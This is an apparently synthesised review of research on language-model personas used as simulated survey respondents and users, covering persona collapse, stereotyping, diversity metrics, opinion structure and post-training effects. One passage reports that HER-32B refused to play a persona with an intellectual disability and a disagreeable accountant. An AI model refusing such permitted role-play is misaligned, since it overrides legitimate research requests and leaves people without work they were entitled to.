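Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, tested a system with two safeguards against stereotyping. Persona-L finds passages in public accounts of life with Down syndrome and gives them to the language model, which then talks to the user as a person with the condition. A second program flags sentences that contain stereotypes. Ten caregivers and specialists created personas and talked to them.

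The participants found the content largely accurate. They recognized the visual schedules and checklists, and one said that a reference to Taylor Swift was about right. They mainly complained that the personas were always happy. One participant noted that everything ended in an exclamation mark, and others said the personas showed no frustration, sadness or struggle. People with Down syndrome already face the assumption that they are permanently cheerful, so the system reproduced a stereotype. The personas also gave long, polished answers, which several participants found implausible.

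The personas with Down syndrome give only cheerful answers. Any one of these answers is realistic, so a program that checks one sentence at a time can't detect the pattern. Looking up better facts doesn't solve the problem either. An assistant tested on these personas would never have to deal with a user who was tired or annoyed.

The study is small, and Wu and colleagues did not interview anyone with Down syndrome. Caregivers can hold stereotypes too. One participant thought working as a waiter was realistic only for people who were "very high functioning", which others might consider a limiting assumption.

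### Do names, interviews or newer models help?

Most of these studies put a label in the prompt, such as "a Hispanic woman". If labels lead a model to write text about a group, researchers might do better with something that members of the group write under, such as a name. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, using five open models and 15 combinations of race and gender. They conveyed identity through a label, a structured field ("a person of gender 'female'"), or a title and surname such as "Ms. Hernandez". They combined each of these with three formats: telling the model that it is the person, asking it to think of the person, or having it continue an interview in which the person has already answered questions about race and gender.

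The wording of the prompt made a large difference. When Lutz and colleagues asked OLMo-2-32B to think of a person explicitly labeled Hispanic, 99% of the resulting self-descriptions were not in English, although the prompt was. When they used surnames in the same format, all of them were in English. Names and interviews also produced fewer marked words in all five models. The number of marked words became more even across groups too, and using names instead of labels lowered its standard deviation across groups by 3 to 11 words, depending on the model.

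It is less clear that names made the personas more accurate. Lutz and colleagues had no human self-descriptions to compare the personas with, and they assumed that self-descriptions shouldn't differ by race or gender alone. A name that had no effect on the model would score very well by that standard, because every persona would sound like the default one. Some names also failed to convey the intended group. The models occasionally mistook surnames common among Black Americans for French ones, and produced personas such as a history enthusiast from Paris.

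The survey questions in the same study are a better test because real answers exist. For OLMo-2-7B, the best of the five models, the average Wasserstein distance from real opinions was 0.12 with labels in an interview format, and 0.14 with labels in the two ordinary formats or with names in any format. Random answers scored 0.25. So the interview format helped a little in both tasks, while names removed stereotyped words without bringing opinions closer to those of real people.

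Wang and colleagues compared the models' answers with human texts and found that names such as "Darnell Pierre" usually moved the answers closer to those of real Black men and women than labels did. The match was still imperfect, and names improved it less for White people. Names also can't convey most disabilities. Wang and colleagues then tried to restore variety by raising the temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random. At 1.4, GPT-4 began to produce nonsense, and it matched human diversity only on a measure that counts unusual word sequences, which nonsense tends to contain.

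*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) examines a related question, how assistants treat users from different groups. It gave seven models the same questions with six kinds of cue about the user, including names, explicit statements and past conversations. Explicit statements produced larger differences between groups than subtler cues did. But no single cue reliably had the same effect as real people's conversation histories, and the best substitute varied with the task and the attribute. A researcher who replaces explicit statements with names may therefore get smaller differences without knowing whether they match those that real histories would produce.

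Larger models have not helped so far. In Lutz and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B produced the most marked words and the least variety. Llama-3.3-70B often identified the most popular answer in a group, but in 88% of cases it gave a single answer a probability above 99.9%. Concentrating probability on one answer can be enough to create a stereotyped population. If 55% of one group and 45% of another agree with a statement, a model that always gives each group's majority answer turns a 10-point gap into a 100-point gap.

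Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with model size. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a higher median excess than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on both surveys and with both kinds of prompt, and Llama 70B exceeded Llama 8B wherever the smaller model's output was usable. The effect remained when they asked for probabilities instead of a single answer, so always picking the majority answer doesn't fully explain it. They tested plain demographic prompts and make no claim about richer personas or models fine-tuned on survey data.

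Wang and colleagues predicted in 2024 that newer models would have the same faults as long as developers trained them mainly to predict online text. Later evidence fits that prediction, at least for variation within groups. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists six studies in which simulated answers varied less than human ones. It also reports that in large replications of experiments, simulated effects correlated with the real ones but were larger on average.

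*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a preregistered study from November, reports the most encouraging recent result on group differences. Its simulated respondents again agreed with each other more than people did, but for three of the four ways of dividing respondents into groups, the simulation predicted which questions would separate the groups and which group would score higher. This seems to conflict with Da Silva and colleagues' finding that simulated differences between groups were almost unrelated to real ones, but the tasks differ. Da Silva and colleagues compared hundreds of narrowly defined groups, and a model can predict which way two broad groups lean without being able to predict how dozens of smaller ones compare. A simulation may therefore help a researcher decide which differences to ask real people about, but it is a poor guide to how large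 those differences are.

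## Do different personas produce different behaviour?

To find out whether a thousand personas behave like a thousand people, a researcher has to compare whole sets of answers, because two people who agree on one question may disagree on many others. Xiao and colleagues, who coined the term "persona collapse", made this comparison for eight models in the revised version of their paper.

The persona set began as 2,000 sampled profiles with 26 attributes each, including age, country, occupation, income, criminal record, hobbies and a level for each of the Big Five personality traits. Annotators removed 856 profiles that contradicted themselves, such as that of a five-year-old accountant, leaving 1,144 personas. They deliberately kept unusual but possible people, such as a neurotic and disagreeable accountant.

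Each model played every persona in three tasks. It rated 44 statements from a standard personality questionnaire, such as whether the persona is talkative, on a scale from 1 to 5. It judged who was in the wrong in 131 moral dilemmas, also on a five-point scale. In the third task, it introduced itself as the persona three times. Xiao and colleagues had human answers only for the personality questionnaire, from 2,058 people in the US who had taken part in Twin-2K-500, a large survey dataset.

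### Measuring how varied a population is

The simplest measure looks at one question at a time. The effective number of answer options is

E = 1 / Σ p_l²,

where p_l is the share of personas that choose option l. If the personas spread evenly over five options, E is 1 / (5 × 0.2²) = 5. If they all choose the same option, E is 1. If 84% choose the midpoint and 8% choose each end of the scale, E is 1 / (0.84² + 0.08² + 0.08²) = 1.39. Three options are in use, but the question hardly separates the personas.

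The other measures treat a persona's 44 personality answers as a point in 44-dimensional space. Personas that answer alike are close together, and a population forms a cloud of points.

Coverage is the share of real people who have at least one persona nearby:

Coverage = (1/M) · #{i : min_j d(h_i, s_j) ≤ r_i}.

Here h_i is one of the M real respondents, s_j is a persona, and d is the distance between their answers. The radius r_i is the distance from respondent i to the fifth-nearest other respondent. A persona must therefore match a respondent with common answers more closely to count than one with unusual answers, whose neighbours are farther away.

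The coverage score to aim for is about 0.89 rather than 1, because even a perfect simulator would miss some respondents. Coverage misses a respondent when the five points nearest to them are all other respondents. If the 1,144 personas were new people from the same population, this would happen with a probability of about (2,057 / 3,201)⁵ = 0.11.

The Hopkins statistic tests for clustering. A program drops random probe points into the space and measures the distance u from each probe to the nearest persona. It also picks some personas at random and measures the distance w from each to its nearest neighbour. In its usual form, the statistic is

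H = Σu / (Σu + Σw).

H is about 0.5 when the personas are scattered at random. It approaches 1 when they form tight clusters, because w is small and most probes land in the gaps. It falls towards 0 when they sit on a regular grid.

Local intrinsic dimension (LID) estimates how many independent ways there are of differing from a given person. On a line, a neighbourhood with twice the radius contains twice as many points. On a flat surface it contains four times as many, and in d dimensions 2^d times as many. The estimate uses the distances r_1 to r_k from a point to its k nearest neighbours:

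LID = −[(1/k) Σ log(r_i / r_k)]⁻¹.

In a space with many dimensions, most of the k neighbours are almost as far away as the farthest one, so the logarithms are close to zero and the estimate is high. Xiao and colleagues give the example of 2,000 points spaced evenly along a line through the 44-dimensional space. The line can be long and has no clusters, but its dimension is 1 because the points differ in only one way.

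### How the eight models compare with people

The table gives the personality results for seven of the models. Fidelity is the rank correlation between the trait levels in the profiles and the personas' scores on the questionnaire. The last column gives the gap, in standard deviations, between personas with high and low levels of the same trait.

| | Effective options | Coverage | Hopkins | LID | Fidelity | High–low gap |
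|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.69 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.98 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.02 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.23 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 2.35 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.36 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 1.36 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
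| MiniMax-M2-Her | 4.49 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

The eighth model, HER-32B, had a coverage of 0.38 and an LID of 6.8. No model came close to people on every measure. Qwen3-4B had the highest coverage, at 0.80, which is not far below the 0.89 that new people would reach. But its LID was only half that of the real respondents, so its personas differed from each other in fewer ways than people do. CoSER-Llama-8B showed the most extreme collapse, with the midpoint making up 84% of its answers and nearly all the rest being 1 or 5.

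Xiao and colleagues recalculated the measures for populations of 50 to 1,100 personas, with five random draws at each size, and concluded that sampling more personas from a single model cannot make up for the collapse. With real people, coverage would rise from about 0.11 to 0.88 over that range.

Coverage is an imperfect measure of behaviour because it also depends on who is in the set. The personas come from several countries and include children, while the human respondents all live in the US. Xiao and colleagues consider the comparison conservative, since the world's population would be even harder to cover. But the mismatch could also make the models look worse than they are. Xiao and colleagues sampled the profiles without reference to the respondents, so some respondents may be left uncovered because no persona has a profile like theirs.

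### Variety that isn't human

Only 6% of real respondents have a MiniMax-M2-Her persona nearby, although the model would be the most diverse in the study if judged on effective options, clustering and LID. Its personas use more of the answer scale than people do and form no clusters, and their LID is well above the human one.

A program that ignored the profiles and picked a random number from 1 to 5 for each statement would produce a similar pattern. It would use all five options equally and vary in all 44 dimensions, but it would also describe many people as both very talkative and very quiet, so its answers would be far from nearly everyone's. MiniMax-M2-Her's answers are not that random, but its fidelity of 0.41 means the profiles influence them much less than they influence the other models' answers.

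The style of MiniMax-M2-Her's self-introductions also depended little on the persona. Xiao and colleagues measured features such as vocabulary, hedging and emotional words, and calculated how much of the variation came from differences between personas. The share was 17%, so three introductions by one persona differed almost as much as introductions by different personas. The model, which its developer trained for role play, often wrote stage directions, such as a persona glancing up and going back to counting seedlings, instead of describing the persona.

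Consistency is no better when used as the only score. Qwen3-4B had the highest share of consistent personas, at 51%, but it relied on a template. Only 57% of its opening sentences were unique, and nearly 14% of its introductions opened with the same sentence apart from names and numbers.

### Fidelity and exaggerated traits

Every model with a fidelity above 0.9 separated high-trait from low-trait personas by more than six standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed and the gap is six, a cut-off halfway between the two groups would misclassify about one persona in 740. Xiao and colleagues treat a gap of two as very large by the standards of personality research.

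That standard is somewhat too strict, because the profiles state the trait levels outright. If researchers ranked real people by their scores on a normally distributed trait and compared the top third with the bottom third, the gap would be about four standard deviations, because sorting people by score also shrinks the spread within each group. Gaps of 8 to 14 are still far too large, but they are two or three times a fair human benchmark rather than seven times.

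Researchers measure fidelity with a rank correlation, which helps explain why high fidelity scores occur alongside large gaps between low-trait and high-trait personas. The correlation is highest when no low-trait persona outscores a high-trait one, and the easiest way to achieve this is to push the two groups to opposite ends of the scale. Real introverts sometimes call themselves talkative, and a simulator that reproduced this would get a lower fidelity score.

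Higher fidelity does not always reduce diversity. Qwen3-32B has the highest fidelity in the table and the second-highest coverage, and MiniMax-M2-Her has the lowest of both. However, high fidelity seems to make the size of the differences less realistic.

### Training models to play characters

The study includes two direct tests of whether training a model for role play makes its personas more individual. The CoSER models are versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B fine-tuned on literary characters. Both used fewer answer options, covered fewer real people and had a lower LID than the models they started from. For Llama, coverage fell from 0.47 to 0.16, and the gap between high-trait and low-trait personas shrank from 7.8 to 4.1 standard deviations. Llama's fidelity also fell and its personas became more alike, so the smaller gap is not the improvement it might seem.

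HER-32B adds reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. This raised LID from 4.6 to 6.8 but lowered coverage further, from 0.56 to 0.38, and widened the gap between high and low traits again. Most of the added variety was therefore of a kind not found in the human sample.

The study covers only two model families, and training on fictional characters is an odd way to prepare a model to answer questionnaires as an ordinary electrician. The study shows that these particular kinds of persona training narrowed the population, but not that training must do so. Because the starting models had already gone through ordinary post-training, it also provides little evidence about where the collapse begins.

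### Convergence without stereotypes

In the moral dilemmas, political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers, so conservative and progressive personas did not take opposite sides. By contrast, political views explained most of the variation in the attitudes to gender roles that Chen and colleagues simulated.

Yet most models varied little on the dilemmas. Qwen3-4B had 1.20 effective options, roughly what results when 91% of personas choose the same answer. These personas converged on one answer for everybody, not on one answer per group. (An earlier version of the paper described the variation as following demographic stereotypes, but the share explained by politics was tiny in that version as well.)

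The task may be part of the explanation. The model has to judge whether the narrator or the other people are in the wrong, and such judgments need not divide people along party lines. The prompt also describes the model as "an impartial, third-person observer", which may discourage it from answering as the persona. Without human answers to the same dilemmas, nobody can tell how much a persona's politics should affect its answers.

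The ranking of models by variety also changed between tasks. CoSER-Llama-8B, the most collapsed model on the personality questionnaire, was the most varied on the dilemmas, with 4.27 effective options. Researchers therefore can't assume that a simulator model will be equally varied on different kinds of questions.

In the self-introductions, the models omitted some attributes far more often than others. Averaged over the eight models, 89% of introductions mentioned the persona's gender and 86% the country, but only 57% mentioned politics, 30% age and 23% social class. These figures are rough because Xiao and colleagues detected attributes by keyword. For instance, "father" counted as a sign of a male persona, although a female persona might mention her father. But social class probably was mentioned rarely, because ambiguous keywords such as "modest" and "comfortable" would have inflated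 its figure.

HER-32B sometimes refused to play a persona. It refused one with an intellectual disability on the grounds that the portrayal might be dehumanizing. It also refused the neurotic, disagreeable accountant whom the annotators had deliberately kept, and one reason it gave was that such a person might not have a stable career in accounting. Unusual people included in a persona set can therefore still be missing from the simulation if the model refuses to play them.

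### Which opinions go together

A synthetic population can match the real distribution of answers to every question and still combine those answers unrealistically within individual personas. Political scientists use the word "constraint" for how well one opinion predicts a person's other opinions. Constraint is fairly weak in real publics. Most people form their views issue by issue, and those with consistent ideologies are mainly people who follow politics closely.

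Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. One of their measures of constraint is the share of variance that lies along the first principal component, the single direction that captures the most variation. If every pair of questions had the same correlation r, this share would be

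(1 + 51r) / 52,

or about 12% for r = 0.1 and 31% for r = 0.3.

Constraint, the degree to which opinions on different issues go together, was substantially higher among the personas than among real people. Controlling for the traits in the profiles reduced it far more for the models than for people, which suggests that simulated opinions go together largely because the same profile drives all of them. The models overemphasized the leading dimension of opinion and lacked secondary ones. Such a population is likely to include too few people who are hard to place on a single left-right line, such as those who are left-wing on taxes and conservative on abortion.

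Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, report results for newer models. They copied the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three US surveys. In one survey, 622 people answered 14 questions on climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. The table shows the results for that survey as multiples of the human value.

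| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between opinions on different issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Share of variance explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |
| Spread of answers within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Two samples of real people differed by less than 10% on the first of these measures, so sampling noise is not the cause. The frontier model, GPT-6.1-Sol, did worst, but the comparison isn't quite fair because it answered all the questions in a single response, where it could see its earlier answers and stay consistent with them. The two open models' answers came instead from separate probabilities for each question.

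Bang and colleagues tried to reduce the correlations by raising the temperature, asking for mixed views and adding backstories. All three lowered the correlations, but mainly because each persona became less consistent with itself. When real respondents answered the same questions again ten days later, 8% of their answers had moved to the other side of the scale's midpoint. For Qwen's personas with these changes, the figure was 15–18%. When the team forced the personas to answer as consistently as people do, the excess correlations came back. As with MiniMax-M2-Her, noise can look like individuality unless each persona is asked the same questions more than once.

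Suchecki and Florès found a similar loss of structure outside the US. They measured the effective number of dimensions in the answers to their 15 attitude questions, using the formula for effective answer options but with shares of variance in place of shares of answers. The European respondents' answers had 9.7 effective dimensions, compared with 5.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash's personas and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini's. Running the same persona repeatedly did not restore the missing differences, as it added variation equal to only 12% of the disagreement among real people that the profiles leave unexplained.

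### Good averages, wrong structure

A method can improve the answers to individual questions without improving the relationships between those answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of making Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, answer as ten groups such as Germans, women and conservatives. One was an ordinary persona prompt. The other was OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the model that its developers fine-tuned on posts from Reddit forums where members of each group answer questions. The team collected 500 answers per group to each of 193 questions from the World Values Survey.

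OpinionGPT's answer distributions were closer to the real ones for eight of the ten groups. Williams and colleagues then calculated how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were correlated across the groups, for both people and the simulation, and compared the two sets of correlations.

| | Match between questions | Match between topics |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | 0.158 | 0.240 |
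| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Shuffled human answers | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The ranking reversed, but neither method did well. Someone who looked only at the answer distributions would have chosen OpinionGPT and missed that its links between broad topics were no better than chance.

The reversal is less certain than the poor scores. OpinionGPT did better than the persona prompt on a second measure, the average size of the errors in the correlations between questions. Each correlation also comes from only ten group averages, and the groups overlap. The study therefore tests whether groups that differ on one question also differ on another, whereas Bang and colleagues measured whether opinions go together within individuals. The study's result resembles that of Da Silva and colleagues, whose simulated groups also differed in the wrong places.

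### Larger and newer models

Most of the models that Xiao and colleagues tested are small and open, and none is a proprietary frontier model. An earlier version of their paper included Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, which showed the same pattern as Qwen3-32B. Its coverage was 0.71, its LID 5.4, its fidelity 0.95 and its gap 13.7 standard deviations. No published results seem to cover the full set of measures on the largest commercial models, but other studies have tested such models for similar problems.

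*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) is the broadest study. It compares 37 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 questions about their work and their attitudes to change. Each model played 100 of these employees, using 11 facts about each person, including age, job level and sector.

The models' answers were again too coherent. The questionnaires divide into subscales for related but distinct attitudes, such as vigour and dedication at work. A third of the subscale pairs were too similar to tell apart on a standard test in the human answers, compared with an average of two thirds in the models' answers. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), a follow-up that uses the same employees, reports an average correlation between questions of 0.36 for language models and 0.22 for people. The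 first component accounts for 49% of the variance in the models' answers and 28% in the human ones.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also combined five comparisons with the human data, including answer distributions, correlations and differences between groups, into a score from 0 to 1. The real answers of the 100 employees scored 0.89. The best model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.81, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.79 and GPT-5.5 only 0.61. A Gaussian copula, a statistical method that involves no language model, scored 0.82. It draws random answers with the right distribution for each question and the right correlations between questions. The team fitted it only to the other 163 employees, so the fit used no data from the people it was imitating.

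The copula improved more with additional respondents than the best language model did. On the parts of the score that measure distributions, correlations and reliability, both scored 0.69 with ten respondents. With 200, the copula scored 0.82 and the language model 0.74. This result, from different models and a different population, supports Xiao and colleagues' conclusion about sample size.

The study is also another example of convergence without exaggerated group differences. Changing only a persona's role from ordinary employee to manager moved the answers by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the 0.46 difference between real managers and other employees. Changing the gender moved the answers by only 0.06, and the real men and women did not differ significantly. The models got the size of these group differences about right but made the individuals too coherent.

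Richer profiles may not help much. According to *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), they fail to match individuals because simulated answers mostly track the average human answer to each question. In Twin-2K-500, the source of Xiao and colleagues' human respondents, the average simulated and average real answers correlated at 0.69 across 49 questions. A model can achieve that by predicting which statements people tend to agree with, even if it can't predict how individuals differ.

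Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested six models with a measure much like coverage. For each real respondent to two US surveys, they found the simulated respondent with the most similar full set of answers, and compared the distance between the two with the distances between samples of real people. All six models left real respondents without a close match. Under the main settings, they even did worse than a program that draws each answer separately from the human distribution for that question. This program reproduces none of the correlations between answers, but its respondents vary enough to be closer to more real people than the language models' respondents are. A copula did better than every model here too, although it can only imitate surveys that real people have already answered.

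## Why do simulated people converge?

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for this convergence: post-training rewards typical answers, models trained as assistants simulate users poorly, profiles contain too little information, and a fixed profile leaves out how people change from one situation to another. All four could be true at once, but they imply different remedies.

### Training that rewards typical answers

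A base model learns to predict text by a vast number of people, so it gives some probability to most of the things that any of them might write. Post-training changes these probabilities. Typically, annotators compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer adjusts the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from its starting point. The ideal solution to this problem has a known form,

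q(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(r(y) / β).

Here p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after this training, r(y) is its reward, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators systematically favour familiar text, which they call typicality bias, and they report finding this bias in preference datasets. To see its effect, suppose that several answers are equally good but that annotators give each one a bonus of α log p(y), which is larger for more familiar answers. The formula then becomes

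q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β).

If the exponent is 3, three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% end up with 78%, 17% and 5%.

The same sharpening could explain why simulated groups sometimes look stereotyped and sometimes all look alike. In the earlier example, where 55% of one group and 45% of the other agree with a statement, an exponent of 3 turns these shares into 65% and 35%, widening the gap from 10 points to 29. If the shares are 80% and 70%, they become 98.5% and 92.7%, and the gap shrinks to 6 points. So sharpening widens the gap when the two groups lean in opposite directions and can nearly erase it when both lean the same way, as may have happened in the moral dilemmas that Xiao and colleagues used. But it never reverses the order of two groups on a yes-or-no question, so it can't explain why simulated groups often rank in the wrong order.

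The stage of training seems to matter too. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, preserves variety, while optimizing for preferences afterwards reduces it. After that later step, 40–79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark drew answers that all had the same meaning. Some of this agreement is desirable, since TruthfulQA tests whether models answer truthfully. The loss of variety also isn't universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models vary more than the text they are supposed to match, depending on the dataset.

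Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy. Instead of requesting one joke about coffee, the user asks the model for five, each with a probability, and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. If this recovers unusual answers, post-training made them unlikely as a reply to a single direct request but did not erase them from the model.

Much of this method's benefit may come from asking for a list, which lets the model avoid repeating itself, rather than from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the method with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions that have many. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 93% of the possibilities and the original verbalized prompt 78%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92% and 89%. The probabilities are also of limited use for simulation, because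 they might show a researcher that 20% of people would choose an answer, but not which personas would choose it or whether those personas hold other unusual views.

### Do different models converge on the same answers?

If annotators everywhere favour familiar text, models from different developers should converge on the same answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* with 100 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot. They collected 50 answers per request from each of 25 models and compared the answers' embeddings. Within a single model, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth. Dividing a persona set among several simulator models may therefore add less variety than researchers expect.

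These numbers show some convergence, but less than the raw scores suggest. Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2, as a reference point. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two sensible answers to the same request will resemble each other more than that. They reanalysed answers from the original study and found that pairs expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20–32% of them exceeding 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method intended to increase variety.

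Neither study has human answers for comparison. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 81% of the responses mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity and might mention one nearly as often as the models did. The team collected human answers in a small pilot but excluded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

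The wording of the request made a difference. Telling the model to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid what most models would write, reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 34% of classifiable answers. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the sameness comes from pretraining data, from alignment or from models learning from each other's output. Their results fit the typicality explanation, but shared training data could produce the same pattern.

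### Assistants playing users

Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, argues that many reported failures of simulated people come from choosing the wrong kind of model. Kang describes base models as human-language mixture models. What a person says next depends on who is speaking, so

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz,

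where u is the next utterance, c is the conversation so far, and z stands for the speaker's identity, beliefs and intentions. To predict u well, a base model has to spread its probability over many possible speakers. Post-training concentrates the probability on one speaker, a helpful assistant. If a researcher then asks the model to play a user, the result is an assistant's idea of a user.

Kang compared seven open base models with their post-trained versions by having each model write the user's next turn in conversations from five collections. The table shows how well each model predicted its own text and text by real people on Reddit, measured in nats per token. Lower numbers mean better prediction.

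| | Its own text | Human text |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B, base | 2.85 | 2.37 |
| Mistral 24B, post-trained | 2.35 | 2.60 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 3.05 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 1.19 | 4.45 |

Both base models predicted human text better than their post-trained versions did. The difference was very large for Qwen, whose post-trained version was on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 86 equally likely ones, compared with 13 for the base version. The base models were still imperfect mixtures of human speakers. A model that matched people exactly would have the same number in both columns, but the base models' own text was less predictable than human text, which suggests that they are too random. By this standard, the post-trained Mistral was closer to a match.

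One of Kang's tests used a travel-planning task in which the user has a private list of wishes. When the assistant opened by asking how the user was, a real person and a base model both replied that they were fine. A post-trained model instead asked for Covid-friendly places with outdoor seating. Across model families, post-trained simulators expressed three to seven times as many preferences per turn as people or base models. An assistant tested on such users would rarely need to find out what they want.

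The advantage of base models was smaller for the order of conversational moves, such as whether a user gives information after a request. On this measure, the post-trained version of Qwen2.5-14B was slightly closer to people than the base version. The base and post-trained models also differed in their prompts as well as their training, since the base models continued a dialogue while the post-trained ones were instructed to simulate a user. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on simulated users, cites evidence that mode collapse, flattery and unstable personas are less pronounced in base models, but adds that base models remain sensitive to prompt wording.

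The main argument against base models is that they follow profiles poorly. A base model can write like users in general without writing like the particular person a profile describes. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, gave models the traits of real annotators and had them predict how each annotator would rate a text. Large models trained on preferences made the best use of profiles. Given the profiles, the base version of Llama-2-70B explained 40% of the variation in one set of toxicity ratings, while Tulu-2-dpo-70B, a preference-trained relative, explained 51%. On irony, the base model explained none of the variation and the preference-trained model explained only 4%.

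This evidence also has a weakness, because the models had to pick from a list of options after reading instructions, which is a skill that post-training teaches. A base model might do better when given a life story to continue, which is how Kang uses base models, following Anthology's method. Kang also had a base model write several candidate replies and an assistant model choose one without rewriting it. This kept nearly all of the base model's variety on Reddit and came closer to the human order of conversational moves than any of the larger models did alone.

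### Profiles that predict very little

Hu and Collier also measured how much a profile could help predict people's responses. They took ten datasets in which people had rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony, and used a regression to separate the effect of the text from the effect of the rater's traits. The traits, which included age, gender and sometimes attitudes, explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation in ratings, with a median of about 3%. By contrast, traits, attitudes and behaviour together explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election. A profile can therefore be far more useful for predicting someone's vote than for predicting whether they will find an email rude.

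The regression was linear and ignored interactions between traits, so the true figures may be somewhat higher. Suchecki and Florès later found that profiles also left most of the variation in real attitudes unexplained in European survey data.

Thin profiles cause convergence only because simulators tend to give each persona the typical answer for its profile. If profiles explain 3% of the variance and the simulator always gives the average answer for the profile, the standard deviation of the simulated answers is √0.03, or about 17%, of the real one. A simulator that drew each answer at random from the correct distribution would keep all of the variance, however thin the profile. Thin profiles also cannot explain why simulated groups are too far apart, because averaging does not change the group means.

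More detail in a profile helps if it is relevant. Hu and Collier found that models did better on survey questions when the profile was more predictive of people's answers. At best, the models explained 81% of the variance that a regression trained on the real answers could explain. On the rating tasks, where traits predicted little, adding profiles improved results only slightly and inconsistently.

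Lin and colleagues describe how a model can use the situation to fill in details that a profile leaves out. In their example, a simulated 30-year-old man may become a serious athlete when a health coach uses technical language, and someone less active when another coach speaks in general terms. If L is the profile and A is the assistant (here, the coach), the man's other traits X should follow P(X | L), but in the simulation they follow P(X | L, A).

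Lin and colleagues detected this drift by asking simulated users about traits that no assistant could change, such as race. The answers differed depending on what they had just encountered. Specifying traits relevant to the task reduced the drift, while specifying less relevant ones had inconsistent effects and sometimes made it worse. The same mechanism could also make personas converge, since everyone who meets the technical coach might become an athlete. However, the study compared conditions and did not examine the variety within each one.

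### One profile, many situations

Real people behave differently depending on the situation. Someone may be formal in a meeting and joke at dinner with friends. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, argue that a simulation with fixed profiles cannot reproduce the part of this variation that is specific to each person, no matter how detailed the profile or how large the model.

Their proof concerns what is left of behaviour after subtracting the person's average and the situation's average. Suppose Ana and Ben have identical profiles, and we rate their talkativeness from 1 to 5. Ana scores 4 at work and 2 at home, while Ben scores 2 at work and 4 at home. Both people average 3, and so do both situations, so the averages hide the difference completely. Harry and Feng divide what is left into a part that a person's general type predicts and a part that is specific to the person,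 which they call Δ. They make two assumptions:

- The persona contains no information about Δ beyond the person's type and demographics.
- The situation in which the person appears contains no such information either.

The proof also requires the persona and the situation to be independent of each other once type, demographics and Δ are known. After the same subtraction, the simulated behaviour has the form

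R = g(persona, situation) + noise.

Under these conditions, no term on the right-hand side carries information about Δ, so Cov(R, Δ) = 0. The simulator receives the same inputs for Ana at work as for Ben at work, so its output can't depend on which of them is the talkative one.

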